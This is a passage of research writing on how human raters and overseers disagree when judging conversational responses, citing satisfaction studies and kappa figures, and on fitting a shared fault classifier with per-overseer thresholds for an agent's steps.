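Studies of conversations also show people judging by different standards. Siro and colleagues found that a relevant response satisfied some workers while others wanted an interesting one, and they classed eight of their 40 conversations as subjective because the workers disagreed so strongly. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) notes that earlier models of dialogue ratings didn't carry over to other groups of users, so its researchers collected ratings from both novices and experienced users. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), the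 model that judges responses has a profile of each user and checks a response against that user's own minimum before giving it a high score.

Greater agreement among overseers doesn't necessarily make them better at predicting a user's preferences. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, groups of three outsiders rated whole dialogues that users had already rated themselves. On a five-point scale, the outsiders at first agreed less than chance would predict, with a kappa of −0.13. After two rounds of revision and a discussion, their kappa reached 0.96. The revisions gave them a common standard and moved their scores slightly closer to the user's, but their ratings identified which of two dialogues the user had preferred 71% of the time both before and after. When two outsiders agreed and the third dissented, the user sided with the dissenter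 in about a third of the cases.

If overseers agree on what a fault is and differ only in strictness, the designer can train one step classifier on everyone's verdicts and give each overseer her own threshold. Each threshold is a single number, so a few constructed episodes per person are enough to estimate it. If overseers disagree about what a fault is, the designer needs more data from each of them. In either case, someone has to decide whose standard the agent should meet, because that can't be determined from the verdicts.
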